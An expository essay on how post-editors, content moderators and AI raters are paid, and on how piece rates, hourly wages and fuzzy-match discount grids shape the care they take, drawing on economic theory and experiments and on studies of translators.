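# How reviewers of machine output are paid, and what pay does to the care they take

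## The work of reviewing machine output and the ways it is paid for

Software now drafts translations, flags posts that may break a platform's rules, and answers questions. People still check a good deal of this output, either before anyone relies on it or to improve the software. Post-editors correct machine translations. Content moderators judge the flagged posts. Raters, whom employers also call data workers or AI trainers, compare, score or correct the answers of AI systems. Buyers pay for this work by the word, edit, item or hour, sometimes with a quota or bonus, although the care they want from reviewers is difficult to measure.

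### Three examples of the work

A post-editor works sentence by sentence, with the original on one side and the machine's draft on the other. Nunziatini and Marg (2020), in *Machine Translation Post-Editing Levels*, give an example from a client of their employer, the translation company Welocalize. The English help page reads "Change the size of the logo on the traveler ticket if desired." The machine's Spanish draft began "Si lo deseas, cambia", which the post-editor corrected to "Si lo desea, cambie", changing nothing else. The draft was accurate Spanish, but it used the informal form of address and this client wanted the formal one. The correction changed only two letters, but to make it the post-editor had to read both sentences and keep the client's instructions in mind.

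A moderator reviews one post at a time. Suppose software has flagged a forty-second video of two teenagers shoving each other in a car park. The moderator watches it, decides whether it counts as play, a fight or bullying under the platform's rules, and leaves it up or takes it down. Platforms often buy this work from contractors. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) follows a moderator at Sama, a San Francisco company with a large Kenyan office that supplied most of Facebook's moderation for Africa.

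Moderation is also where companies are most openly replacing reviewers. TikTok is cutting moderators as it moves to "AI-first" moderation, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026). Meta employees describe "skeleton teams", some at half their old size, and AI systems that take down posts they should have left up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replies that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 percent more violations.

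The rater's typical task is preference annotation, which means choosing the better of two or more AI answers, to train or test a model. Say a user asks whether a cake recipe for a 9-inch round tin will fit an 8-inch square one. One answer is a plain yes, and the other is three friendly paragraphs advising the user to cut every ingredient by a fifth. The plain yes is right, because both tins have an area of about 64 square inches, but a rater only learns this by calculating the areas. A rater in a hurry may well pick the friendlier answer.

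### What the buyer orders

The international standard for this work in translation, ISO 18587 (ISO, 2017), defines full post-editing as correcting machine output until the result is comparable to a human translation. Light post-editing aims only for a text that readers can understand. Revision is a separate job in which someone compares a translation with the original to check whether it suits the agreed purpose. Most translators also work with a translation memory, a database of previously translated sentences that software searches for matches to reuse.

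Nunziatini and Marg found that people often take "light" and "full" post-editing to describe how much editing a draft needs, when the terms are meant to describe how good the result has to be. A client who orders full post-editing in Spanish and Finnish is asking for the same quality in both. If the Finnish draft is worse, the Finnish post-editor has to do more work to reach that quality, and whether they earn more for it depends on the pay scheme.

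There is a case for dropping the distinction between light and full post-editing. Rico Pérez (2024), in *Re-thinking Machine Translation Post-Editing Guidelines*, argues that the two levels date from when machine output was much worse, and that translators who attempt light post-editing have trouble telling essential changes from matters of taste and drift into full post-editing. If so, a buyer who pays the light rate may often be getting full work. The people revising the ISO standard have nonetheless kept both levels, though Crossley, in *ISO 18587*, reports that the customer's specifications will now guide the choice between them. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, opened the new draft for comment in September 2026 under a wider title that includes the phrase "non-human translation output". The draft's table of contents lists generative AI and large language models, so correcting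 a chatbot's translation would fall under the same standard.

Researchers also disagree about whether post-editing is a kind of revision. The answer affects pay, because a buyer who thinks the machine has already done the translating will expect to pay only for a check. Several studies support classing it as revision, having found that post-editors spend most of their time in pauses, with their hands off the keyboard, much as revisers do. In *Differentiating editing, post-editing, and revision*, do Carmo and Moorkens argue against this, pointing out that a machine supplies suggestions of unpredictable quality, that the post-editor is responsible for the final text, and that the quickest way to repair a bad sentence is sometimes to delete it and start again. Their argument seems right for poor drafts, but post-editing a good draft looks much more like revision. Whatever the quality of the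 draft, work on each sentence begins with what do Carmo and Moorkens call checking, which means reading the sentence to decide whether to approve or edit it.

### Time, edits and thinking

Hans Krings, a translation scholar, proposed in 2001 a division of post-editing effort that most later research has adopted. Koponen (2016), in *Is machine translation post-editing worth the effort?*, explains it in a survey of the field:

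- Temporal effort is the time the job takes.
- Technical effort is the work of making the changes: deleting, inserting and reordering words.
- Cognitive effort is the thinking, which covers spotting the errors and planning how to fix them.

Time is the sum of the other two, since a post-editor spends it either changing the text or thinking about it.

A buyer can measure a reviewer's time and technical effort more easily than their thinking. A tool can log time, though not always accurately. A common measure of technical effort is edit distance, which is how much the reviewer changed the machine's text. In the Spanish example, the post-editor removed one letter and replaced another in a sentence of 69 characters, an edit distance of about 3 percent. Nobody can measure thinking directly, so researchers have asked post-editors to talk aloud as they work (which slows them down), counted the pauses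 between keystrokes, and tracked where people look.

The number of edits is a poor measure of how much work a correction took. Koponen cites research in which some sentences took much longer to correct than the number of changes would suggest, and others much less. Sentences that need changes to word order or a mistranslated idiom tend to take a long time to edit, while changing the form of a word is quick. Counting edits is even less informative for moderators and raters, who usually click once whether the decision took two seconds or ten minutes.

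### Why careful approval is invisible

Diligence here means the care a reviewer takes to find the errors in an item, including items that turn out to need no change. Those items pose a problem because the buyer receives the same sentence whether the reviewer reads it closely, compares it with the original and looks up a term, or approves it unread.

Counting corrections across a whole job helps only a little. If the machine has made 50 errors in a file of 1,000 sentences, a careful post-editor corrects all 50, while a skimmer corrects only the 30 most obvious. But a careful post-editor would also make 30 corrections if the draft had only 30 errors. To tell the two apart, the buyer would need to know how many errors the draft contained, and finding them is the job the buyer was paying for. Ratings are even harder to check, because someone who picks between two answers by tossing a coin will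 match a careful rater about half the time.

Some software does not record careful reading unless it leads to a change. Girletti and Lefer (2024), in *Introducing MTPE Pricing in Translator Training*, had 20 master's students post-edit short texts in MateCat, an online translation tool that records users' changes and the time they spend on each sentence they change. If a student spent three minutes checking a sentence and left it alone, that time would not be recorded.

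A much larger set of records suggests that better logs would still not show how much care reviewers take. Terribile (2023), in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, analysed about 90 million words of work by 879 linguists at TranslateMedia, a translation company where a second linguist revised every text. These revisers worked through post-edited texts 38 percent faster on average than through human translations, although the company asked for the same quality and paid the same for both. Terribile suggests that the revisers may have taken less care over work they regarded as inferior, or that the post-edited texts may have been better or easier. Neither a researcher nor a buyer could tell from the records which explanation is right.

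A reviewer's error sometimes comes to light later, and how soon depends on who it hurts. A user whose post a moderator wrongly removes has reason to appeal, but if the moderator wrongly leaves a post up, nobody may know enough to complain. A mistranslated instruction can go unnoticed in a manual until a customer follows it. A careless preference judgment goes into a training set with thousands of others, and probably no one will ever trace a fault in the model back to it. Buyers do check some of the work. Nunziatini and Marg describe a linguist marking the errors in a finished text or a sample of it, and raters' employers mix in test items with known answers. These checks cost money, and work outside the sample goes unexamined.

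### The pay schemes

Buyers cannot pay for diligence directly, so they pay for something they can count. In translation this is usually the word. The buyer is often an agency, which sells translation to clients and buys it from freelancers. Slator's *How Much Does Translation Cost* calls per-word rates probably the most common pricing structure, though 64 percent of language companies said they charge by the hour for certain work. These are prices to clients, and a freelancer's terms may differ. According to the American Translators Association, when post-editing spread, some buyers paid for time, some treated machine output like a partial match from a translation memory, and some calculated the edit distance.

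Moderators typically earn an hourly wage and work to a quota. Raters may be paid by the hour or per item. In AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), the median rate in current adverts is $50 an hour.

| Scheme | What the buyer counts | Who bears the risk of a bad machine draft | What tends to go unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per word | Words in the original, usually below the full translation rate | Reviewer, who works longer for the same money | Research, reading the client's instructions |
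| Per word, weighted by matches | Words in the original, less a discount for each band of similarity to stored sentences | Reviewer | The same, plus much of the checking of heavily discounted sentences |
| Per edit | Changes to the machine's text | Mostly the buyer, since more errors mean more edits | Reading sentences that need no change, research |
| Per item | Posts judged or comparisons finished | Reviewer, when an item is slow to judge | Waiting for work, training |
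| Per hour | Time worked | Buyer | Any time the clock misses |
| Per hour with a quota | Time worked, and items finished against a target | Both: the buyer pays for the hour, the reviewer may miss the target | Work outside the shift |

The reviewer did not choose the machine and usually cannot improve it, yet under per-word pay a bad draft lowers the reviewer's hourly earnings. Per-word pay does let both sides know the price before the work starts. Under hourly pay, the buyer pays for the extra time a bad draft takes and has to worry that the reviewer might be slow on purpose.

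Pay for the same piece of work can vary widely with the payment method. Girletti and Lefer's students calculated what they would have earned for post-editing a 196-word product description. At €0.08 a word, everyone would have earned €15.68. At €0.50 a minute, the fastest student would have earned €2 and the slowest €32.50. The edit-based scale paid €0.04 a word to students who had changed up to a quarter of the text and €0.08 a word to those who had changed more, so most would have earned €7.84, and two who had edited slightly more would have earned twice that. Beforehand, nine of 20 students thought payment by time was the fairest method and seven preferred payment by edits. Afterwards, ten of 15 wanted to charge by the word and nobody chose edits. The students had evidently noticed that payment by the word was the most reliable, but this was one small class, and the minutes came from MateCat's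 incomplete log.

### Effective hourly earnings

To compare a piece rate (pay per word, post or comparison) with an hourly wage, one has to convert it:

**effective hourly earnings = piece rate × units completed per hour, unpaid time included**

Hourly pay depends as much on speed as on the rate per word. In Terribile's data, the middle half of post-editing jobs ran at between 530 and 1,440 words an hour. At €0.05 a word, a rate chosen only for simple arithmetic, that is €26.50 to €72 an hour. Both hourly figures are too high because the company's software deleted any stretch of more than two minutes without activity, which removed longer research and the reading of instructions as well as coffee breaks.

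Suppose a post-editor takes on 3,000 words for €150. At 1,000 words an hour, the editing takes three hours and pays €50 an hour. Another hour for the client's instructions, terminology and the invoice lowers the rate to €37.50. If the machine's draft is bad and the speed drops to 600 words an hour, the whole job takes six hours and pays €25 an hour. The same calculation applies to a rater who is paid per comparison and spends part of the day waiting for work. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers, includes waiting for work and unpaid training among the workers' grievances.

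Time spent on extra checking lowers a reviewer's hourly pay, as any other unpaid hour does. If the post-editor with the good draft spends one more hour rereading the sentences that looked fine and finds nothing wrong, the client gets the same file, but the job takes five hours and pays €30 an hour instead of €37.50.

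## What piece rates and hourly pay do to speed and care

An agency wants every error found, but a post-editor paid by the word earns less per hour by rereading. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here the agency) gives work to an agent (the post-editor) who has different interests and knows more about how much care went into it.

Moral hazard is the risk that an agent, once hired, will put in less effort than the principal is paying for, because the principal cannot see how hard the agent works. A post-editor who approves sentences without reading them is an example. Economists distinguish this from adverse selection, in which the principal cannot tell before hiring whether an agent is any good, as with a post-editor whose Finnish is too weak to spot errors. An entrance test would keep out the post-editor with weak Finnish but would not make the other one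 read the sentences.

Paying for results seems the obvious remedy for moral hazard, but economists usually objected that it makes workers bear risks they cannot control. For example, a bad machine draft can lower a post-editor's hourly earnings. Yet risk alone did not seem to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages, including some who could measure output well.

### The multitasking argument

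Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) offered another explanation in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Most jobs have some parts that are easier to measure than others. Paying for the measured parts makes people work harder, but it also draws their attention away from the rest. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and teaching writing in favour of whatever the test covered.

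For a post-editor, the argument goes like this:

1. The post-editor chooses how much effort to put into quantity, *q* (getting through the words), and into care, *c* (looking for errors). Both have a cost in time, tiredness and boredom, written *C(q, c)*.
2. The agency can count words but cannot observe care, so pay can depend only on words: *pay = F + p × q*, where *F* is a fixed sum and *p* is the piece rate.
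3. The post-editor adds quantity until the next bit of it costs as much as it earns, which is *p*. Care earns nothing, so the post-editor adds care only for as long as it costs nothing.
4. The agency raises *p*, and the post-editor speeds up. If quantity and care draw on the same hours and the same concentration, working faster makes care more tiring than before, and the post-editor cuts back on it.

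Under step 3, an unrewarded post-editor may still take some care, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to some limit and need extra pay only to go beyond it.

Some made-up numbers may help. Suppose a post-editor on a flat wage would settle at 10 units of quantity and 10 of care, and the cost of effort is:

*C = ½(q − 10)² + ½(c − 10)² + ½(q − 10)(c − 10)*

The last term creates a trade-off between the two kinds of effort. At a piece rate of 3, the post-editor's best choice is 14 units of quantity and 8 of care. At a piece rate of 6, it is 18 units of quantity and 6 of care, so care falls by one unit for every two units that quantity rises.

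Holmstrom and Milgrom also work out the best piece rate from the buyer's side. In the same notation, it is:

*p = (B_q − B_c × C_qc / C_cc) ÷ (1 + rσ²(C_qq − C_qc² / C_cc))*

*B_q* and *B_c* are the values to the buyer of a little more quantity and a little more care. The terms with two subscripts describe how the cost of one more unit of effort changes as effort rises, and *C_qc / C_cc* is the care lost for each extra unit of quantity, which is a half in the example. The top line is the value of the extra quantity minus the value of the care lost to it. The bottom line reduces the piece rate when the worker dislikes risk (*r*) or luck has a large effect on measured output (*σ²*). In the example, if one unit of care is worth two units of quantity, the top line is zero and the buyer should pay no piece rate, however accurately the agency can count words.

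Holmstrom and Milgrom get a more extreme result for building work. A homeowner could offer a builder a bonus for finishing on time, but few do. Suppose the job is worthless without attention to detail, the homeowner cannot measure that attention, and the builder can switch any hour from detail to speed. Any bonus for speed then takes all the builder's attention away from detail, so a fixed fee is best. A fixed fee gives the builder no reason to prefer one use of the time over another, and the result depends on the builder then doing what the homeowner asks. That assumption is generous, but the case for paying reviewers by the hour depends on a similar one. An hourly wage removes the reason to hurry, but it doesn't give reviewers a reason to spend the time checking.

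Buyers can also give the countable and uncountable parts of the job to different people. Translation companies do something similar when they have a second linguist revise the post-editor's text. But a reviser who is also paid by the word has the same incentive to put speed ahead of care.

### When the argument fails

The argument holds only if quantity and care compete, and sometimes they don't. Reading the client's terminology list before starting prevents errors and also saves time on later sentences. If the last term of the example's cost function is negative, a piece rate of 3 raises quantity to 14 and care to 12. That may be realistic for preparation, but it is much less so for rereading sentences that look fine, which takes time without speeding up any other work.

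Professional pride weakens the effect but doesn't reverse it. A post-editor who hates to let an error through finds each cut in care more painful than the last, so *C_cc* in the formula is large. If *C_cc* were four times as large as in the example, an extra unit of quantity would reduce care by an eighth of a unit instead of half a unit.

The hope of repeat work can also give freelancers a reason to take care, since careless work may eventually lose them the client. Holmstrom and Milgrom use a related idea to explain why a magazine might pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage. In their model, contractors own the lasting value they build up, so they have a reason to look after it even when their pay rewards volume. For a writer, that value would presumably include a reputation with readers and other editors. Post-editors who work for agencies are also paid by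 the word, but they usually have no byline to help them build such a reputation.

### Windshields at Safelite

Piece rates can make people work faster. The best-known evidence comes from Safelite, a large American company that installs car windshields. It moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates in 1994 and 1995. In *Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)*, a Harvard case study by Hall, Lazear and Madigan, the executive John Barlow complains that installers spent only two and a half hours of an eight-hour shift putting in windshields.

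In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (1996) analysed 19 months of company records covering 3,707 installers. The new scheme paid about $20 per piece of glass on average, and installers who earned less than roughly $11 an hour over a week were paid that hourly rate instead. At the average piece rate, an installer had to fit more than 4.4 pieces in an eight-hour day to earn more than the guarantee, but the mean under the new scheme was 3.23. Many installers were therefore still paid something close to an hourly wage.

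Even so, Lazear found that output per worker was 36 percent higher under piece rates, after adjusting for month and year, and 20 percent higher when he compared installers with their own earlier records. So a little over half of the gain came from the same people working faster. Much of the rest came from a change in who worked there, since retention of the most productive installers improved relative to the others and new recruits were fast for their experience. Some of the remainder reflected the order in which Safelite introduced the scheme.

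The published version of *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000) reports a total gain of 44 percent. The difference from the 36 percent figure is probably mostly arithmetic, because that figure is a coefficient of 0.36 on the logarithm of output, which converts to a gain of about 43 percent.

Lazear gives no figures for faulty installations before and after the change, but he describes how Safelite dealt with them. Under one rule, installers who broke a windshield had to refit it in their own time and pay for the new glass before they could take another paid job. Under another, the company assigned the repair to a random colleague in the same shop, who also did it unpaid. The colleagues knew whose mistake they were fixing and pressed repeat offenders to improve or leave.

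These rules penalized installers for carelessness, so Safelite is weak evidence about what piece rates do to care. Lazear says the case for piece rates was unusually strong there, since the company could count output easily, faults soon came to light and managers knew who was responsible. An agency could also make post-editors correct their mistakes without pay, but only the mistakes that somebody found. The evidence on speed is much better. Safelite did not choose at random who moved to piece rates first, but comparing each installer's output before and after the move removes the differences between people, and the gain grew over time.

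### Experiments that measured quality

To test the multitasking argument properly, researchers need to measure quality while workers believe nobody is looking. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) did this in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, with 126 workers at five firms in Fujian, in southeastern China. The workers did simple jobs such as packing alarms or fitting parts into clocks. Managers counted each person's output but inspected at most 5 percent of it, and didn't record who had made the items they inspected. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and traced it to the worker who made it.

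After a round of ordinary work, the researchers picked half of the workers at random to receive a letter offering a bonus for each unit above an hourly target. The others got a letter that merely encouraged them to work hard. In the next round the two groups swapped. The bonus offer was generous, adding about 40 percent to base pay. Some of the firms normally paid by the hour and others by the piece, and the effect of the bonus, compared with the encouraging letter, depended heavily on which:

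| Workers' ordinary pay | Change in output per hour | Change in defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | +16.2% | +72.4% |
| Flat hourly wage | +29.0% | +97.0% |
| Piece rate | +3.7% | Not statistically significant |

Across all workers, the number of defects per hour roughly doubled. Someone who had been packing 100 units an hour and spoiling two would have gone up to 116 and spoiled four. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake does. A clock factory might accept two more faulty clocks in return for 14 more good ones, but the publisher of a medicine leaflet should not accept a similar increase in mistranslated doses.

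The small effect on workers who already earned piece rates does not show that piece rates are harmless. Hong and colleagues think these workers were already close to their top speed, so a bonus could not change much. By the same reasoning, they may have given up some care long before the experiment started. The experiment cannot show whether they had, because the two groups worked in different factories on different tasks, and their ordinary pay was not assigned at random. The published version of *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) also reports a statistically significant loss of quality only among the workers on flat wages.

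The design is strong for those workers, with random assignment, hidden inspection and each person observed with and without the bonus. It is less certain how well the result applies to reviewing, because packing an alarm takes less thought than checking a translation. Each session also lasted only about three days and the workers knew the bonus was temporary, so they had little reason to worry about what managers would eventually notice. The encouraging letter on its own raised output by about 9 percent, so both money and attention from management had an effect.

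Several other experiments found no such loss of quality. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hossain and List in one of the same factories, where a bonus for quantity did not lower quality. Managers there could observe quality, and Hong and colleagues argue that this difference explains much of the disagreement in the field. In most earlier studies, they argue, workers knew that someone could see how good their work was, even if their pay did not depend on it.

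In one experiment, the *Journal of Public Economics* paid academic referees for submitting their reports on time. Chetty, Saez and Sandor found that the referees became much quicker and that the quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, did not change. Their reports to the authors, who did not know their names, became slightly shorter. Shorter reports are not necessarily worse, but the only part of the work that shrank was the part for which the referees could not be held accountable.

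Some evidence also directly contradicts the theory. Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Carrots That Look Like Sticks*, try to reconcile the multitasking argument with the mixed evidence for it. According to Hong and colleagues, an earlier version of this work found that people on piece rates produced better work than people on a flat wage. Workers may take an offer of piece rates as a sign that somebody will inspect the pieces. If so, the effect should fade once they learn that nobody does. Kim and Slonim, also cited by Hong and colleagues, found that people paid a high flat wage to enter data made better entries, apparently in return for the generous pay, but not more of them. Some of these studies used temporary workers, who would not have had time to find out how closely their employer was checking.

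The experiments suggest that a new reward for quantity can lower quality a great deal when workers are sure that nobody is checking, but may do little harm when they think somebody might be. Post-editors, moderators and raters all have their work checked to some degree, so the effect on them depends on how much checking they expect.

### What translators say about low fees

Evidence from translation is much weaker, and most of it concerns the size of the fee, not how the buyer calculates it. Kristiina Abdallah, a translation scholar, interviewed eight Finnish translators repeatedly between 2005 and 2009 for a chapter in *Translators' Agency*, edited by Kinnunen and Koskinen (2010). They worked for translation companies as employees, subcontractors or freelancers, and mostly did ordinary translation, not post-editing.

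Abdallah treats the translator as an agent with two principals: the translation company, which pays, and the reader, who has no contract with the translator but depends on the result. She found that the company can behave badly too, for instance by demanding high quality without supplying the terminology or background the translator needs. She calls it double moral hazard when the company and the translator each cut corners at the other's expense, and triple moral hazard when together they let the reader down.

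A subcontractor whom Abdallah calls Miia started as a student and put a lot of effort into her translations, which she saw as demonstrations of her skill. After a few months she worked out how little she was making per hour, and she said quality suffered as a result. When she asked for more money, the company took a long time to answer and then gave her a small raise. Later she switched to a kind of text she could translate quickly, set a time limit for each job and refused to go a minute over it. Her earnings rose to €20 an hour, and she described this to Abdallah as getting her revenge.

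Kaija, a freelancer, said in one extract that she still spent too much time on her work because she did not want to produce anything shoddy. In another, she said she had dropped some of her checks after the company decided to cut fees, asking "why should I check this and that, they don't pay me for it". She said she no longer felt guilty about it.

These accounts fit moral hazard, but they do not quite fit the multitasking argument. In that model, a lower piece rate makes speed less rewarding and should leave more effort for care, yet Miia and Kaija took less care because the pay was low. Abdallah explains this by what Silver and Hayes, two writers on business ethics, call the sucker effect, in which people who discover that they have been more committed than the other side cut back to avoid being taken advantage of. A simpler explanation is that someone who needs a certain income has to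 work faster when the rate per word falls. In either case, a buyer who lowers the piece rate to slow reviewers down could get hurried work from resentful reviewers.

The interviews are good evidence of how underpaid translators think about checking, but not of how much quality fell. Abdallah selected the eight translators for variety, and nobody graded their translations. Low pay also came with poor source texts and missing information, so the effects of each are hard to separate. Six of the eight had no contact with the main client, which makes it difficult to build a good reputation. By the second round of interviews, half of the translators had left the industry.

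### Fees and graded translations in Iran

In *The Effect of Translators' Payment on the Quality of Translations*, Jalali and Imani (2024) asked 49 experienced Iranian translators for recent translations, some well paid and some badly paid. Ten translators sent in a total of 37. The researchers marked the translations out of ten for accuracy and expression, and concluded that low fees had not prevented good work.

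Most of the marks support that conclusion. The translators considered the fee too low for 22 of the translations, and 19 of those scored nine or more. One translator was unhappy with the fee for all three of his texts, and each scored 9.5. In interviews, some translators said that poor work would damage their reputation and that they felt committed to their clients whatever the pay. The same motives weaken the multitasking argument.

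The remaining three translations scored 8, 6.5 and 5. All three were among those with low fees, while every translation that the translators considered acceptably paid scored at least nine. The average mark was about 9.4 for the badly paid work and 9.8 for the rest. That gap could easily be chance, because there were so few translations and two people were responsible for all three low marks. But the result doesn't show that fees make no difference either, because most of the translations scored a full ten, so the scale could not have distinguished a good translation from a slightly better one.

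A bigger problem is that the translators chose which texts to send, and few people would volunteer their most careless work. The 39 who refused, mostly because of confidentiality, may also have differed from the ten who agreed. The Finnish interviews do not really conflict with Jalali and Imani's result, though their paper contrasts the two. Abdallah reported what translators said about their habits and did not measure the quality of their work.

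The most informative case is a translator with 15 years' experience who sent in eight translations. Four paid about 0.6 US cents a word and scored between 9.75 and 10. The other four paid about 0.25 cents. Two of these scored just as well, but the others scored 8 and 6.5, with missing words and mistranslations. He told the researchers that he took less care when the fee was low. However, someone else had edited the well-paid translations, which had then appeared under his name in an online magazine for blind readers. The badly paid ones had not been published. His higher marks could therefore be due to the money, the byline or the editor. To separate these, researchers would have to assign fees at random for similar texts, keep everything else the same, and have people who did not know the fees mark the results.

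## Fuzzy-match discounts in translation

Agencies paid less for partly finished text long before machine drafts became common. When a client's new document resembles an old one, the translator's software fills in sentences from the translation memory, and the agency pays a lower rate for them. The rate falls further as the match gets closer.

### How software scores a match

Translation memory software splits a document into segments, usually sentences, and compares each one with the original sentences in its memory. A stored sentence that partly resembles the new one is a fuzzy match, and the software scores the resemblance as a percentage. A high score means only that the two originals are alike, so the stored translation may still be wrong.

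Most programs use private scoring formulas. One public formula counts the three-character runs that two sentences share, doubles that number, and divides it by the total number of runs in both. "Press the green button" has 20 such runs, "Press the red button" has 18, and they share 13, so the score is 2 × 13 ÷ 38, or 68 percent. A program that counted whole words would give 75 percent, because three of the four words are the same.

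Guyon (2012), writing for Canada's Translation Bureau, ran four short sentences through two programs: "Our country is beautiful", "Our country is big", "Our country is strong" and "Our country is important". One program scored the match at 75 percent and the other at 80 percent, because the second gives some words more weight than others. Guyon thinks neither figure means much, since "our country is" takes no effort to translate and the hard part is choosing the adjective.

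### From scores to a price

A discount grid sorts the scores into bands and gives each band a share of the full rate. The agency multiplies the number of words in each band by that share and pays for the total, called the weighted word count. The table combines the typical differences listed in *Match rates from translation memories and LiveDocs corpora*, a help page for the translation program memoQ, with the default rates for translators in *Calculate translation costs*, a help page for the online translation platform Smartcat.

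| Match score | What usually differs in a sentence of eight words or more | Share of the full rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 75% | More than two words | 100% |
| 75–84% | Two words | 70% |
| 85–94% | One word | 40% |
| 95–99% | Only numbers, punctuation, spaces or formatting codes | 10% |
| 100% or more | Nothing | Unpaid |

A score above 100 percent means that some of the sentence's context also matches, such as the sentences before and after it. According to memoQ's page, the score measures differences less reliably in short segments.

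Here is an invented job of 10,000 words at €0.10 a word, with a gentler grid than Smartcat's:

- 4,000 new words at the full rate count as 4,000.
- 3,000 words in fuzzy matches at 60 percent count as 1,800.
- 3,000 words in exact matches at 10 percent count as 300.

The agency pays for 6,100 words, or €610 instead of €1,000. The translator gets €30 of that for the 3,000 words of exact matches. A translator who does 350 new words an hour earns €35 an hour at the full rate. Exact matches are paid at a tenth of that rate, so to earn the same from them, the translator must check 3,500 words an hour and finish all 3,000 in 51 minutes. That leaves about 15 seconds to read a 15-word sentence in both languages and decide whether anything is wrong.

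The program used to analyse a file also changes the price. In 2015, Parra Escartín and Arcedillo analysed the same file of about 7,000 words in two programs (*Machine translation evaluation made fuzzier*). SDL Trados Studio put 1,044 words in the 95–99 percent band, while memoQ put only 231 there and counted more words as new. At Smartcat's default rates, the Trados analysis comes to 4,217 weighted words and the memoQ analysis to 4,739. At €0.10 a word, the translator would earn €52 more for the same work if the agency used memoQ.

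Translators do not always do better with memoQ. In *Internal fuzzy matching*, a forum post, the translator Murray applied the same discount grid to the same file in four programs. Pay came out between 82 and 86 percent of the full price, and memoQ gave the lowest figure.

The weighted count can fall after work starts. If two translators share a document on Smartcat and one confirms a sentence that resembles a later sentence, the other translator is paid the discounted rate for the later sentence, although both sentences were new when the job began.

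### Where the discounts came from

Translation memories suited software companies especially well, because most of the text in a new version of a manual came from the old one. In *The TM Revolution*, Gordon (1997) promoted the program made by his employer, Trados. Its "Analyse" function counted the exact matches, fuzzy matches and new text before anyone started translating. Gordon suggested that translation companies base their quotations on these counts, and said they could share the benefits with clients. The savings he listed, such as 45 to 50 percent at a Swedish telecommunications company, are a vendor's claims.

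Tiered prices were in use by the following year. Avery (1999), in *Case study*, describes a contract that the EU's Translation Centre awarded to a British agency, Eiger Translations, in May 1998. Eiger translated weekly batches of trade mark applications into English and charged according to the level of match, with no charge for exact matches. Each finished batch went into the memory and affected the match counts for the next one, and the share of exact matches kept growing.

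*Beyond Translation Memory* (Garcia, 2009) describes how translators benefited from the technology at first. Early users kept their memories on their own computers, worked faster and had little competition for high-tech jobs. Agencies then began sending out files already filled with matches from memories they controlled, and imposed compulsory price cuts that translators called "Trados discounts". By about 2000, large corporate clients were keeping the memories themselves and using them to push down the agencies' prices. In *How to Price Fuzzy Matches and 100% Matches in CAT*, a forum post asking for advice, the translator Dow (2001) wrote that agencies seemed to expect a discount.

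### Whether effort falls with the score

The grids are based on the assumption that a closer match takes less work. Parra Escartín and Arcedillo tested this by timing ten in-house translators at a Spanish translation company as they worked on a software guide. They excluded two translators, one for leaving too many errors and the other for using a typing aid that was supposed to be off. The table gives the average speeds of the other eight. The third column shows their speed on new text divided by their speed in each band, which is the share of the full rate that would keep their hourly earnings the same.

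| Match score | Words per hour | Share of the rate that keeps hourly earnings level | Smartcat's default |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text | 1,099 | 100% | 100% |
| 75–84% | 1,297 | 85% | 70% |
| 85–94% | 1,923 | 57% | 40% |
| 95–99% | 1,712 | 64% | 10% |
| 100% | 2,461 | 45% | Unpaid |

(For the 95–99 percent band, the paper prints an average of 1,477 words an hour, but its figures for the eight translators average 1,712.)

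The translators worked faster on closer matches, so buyers have grounds for some discount. But the translators were only a little over twice as fast on exact matches as on new text, and at a rate of 10 percent they would have to be ten times as fast to earn the same per hour. They were also unusually fast overall. Parra Escartín and Arcedillo give the industry's standard speed for new text as 313 to 375 words an hour, about a third of these translators' speed. Even so, only one of the eight worked through exact matches at more than 3,500 words an hour, roughly ten times the standard speed for new text.

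Translators worked more slowly in the 95–99 percent band than in the one below it. In most of these sentences, the words were identical and only the formatting codes had changed, for example because part of the sentence had become a link. Placing the codes took longer than expected from the match score. That band held only 231 words, so its average is less reliable than the others.

The effect of matches on speed also varies between translators. The one who was fastest from scratch translated 1,701 words an hour that way, but only 1,592 when correcting matches of 75 to 84 percent. Smartcat's grid would have cut this translator's rate by 30 percent for the slower work.

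These speeds are a limited basis for setting rates because they come from one text and one language pair, and they leave out time spent on instructions, queries and final checks. The translators were in-house staff, who presumably did not lose money by reading exact matches carefully. Freelancers paid on a steep discount grid might work faster, but that would not show that the checking needs less time.

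Researchers have also compared fuzzy matches with machine drafts, but the results are mainly of historical interest because the machine translation systems are out of date. *Productivity and quality in the post-editing of outputs from translation memories* (Guerberof Arenas, 2012) found no significant difference in speed or quality between correcting machine drafts and matches of 85 to 94 percent. In the 2015 experiment, translators corrected drafts from an older, rule-based system at 1,329 words an hour, slightly faster than they corrected matches of 75 to 84 percent.

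Moorkens and Way (2016), in *Comparing Translator Acceptability of TM and SMT Outputs*, asked seven translators to rate 60 German suggestions without knowing where they came from. Half were machine translations and half were fuzzy or exact matches. On average, the translators rated the machine translations higher than the matches, and only matches above 90 percent were rated higher than the machine translations. Ratings of the matches still correlated closely with their match scores (0.84), which supports the idea behind the discount grids. All seven translators judged 11 of the 30 matches unusable, including five that scored around 50 percent. The study measured opinions about usefulness and did not time any corrections.

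*Post-Editing Neural Machine Translation vs. Translation Memory Segments* (Sánchez-Gijón, Moorkens and Way, 2019) reports a later blind test that timed eight translators. They made fewer changes to drafts from a newer, neural system than to fuzzy matches, but spent 22.5 seconds per segment on the drafts and 20.5 on the matches, a difference that was not statistically significant. The matches may have taken longer to correct than usual because the test did not highlight what had changed, as translation programs normally do.

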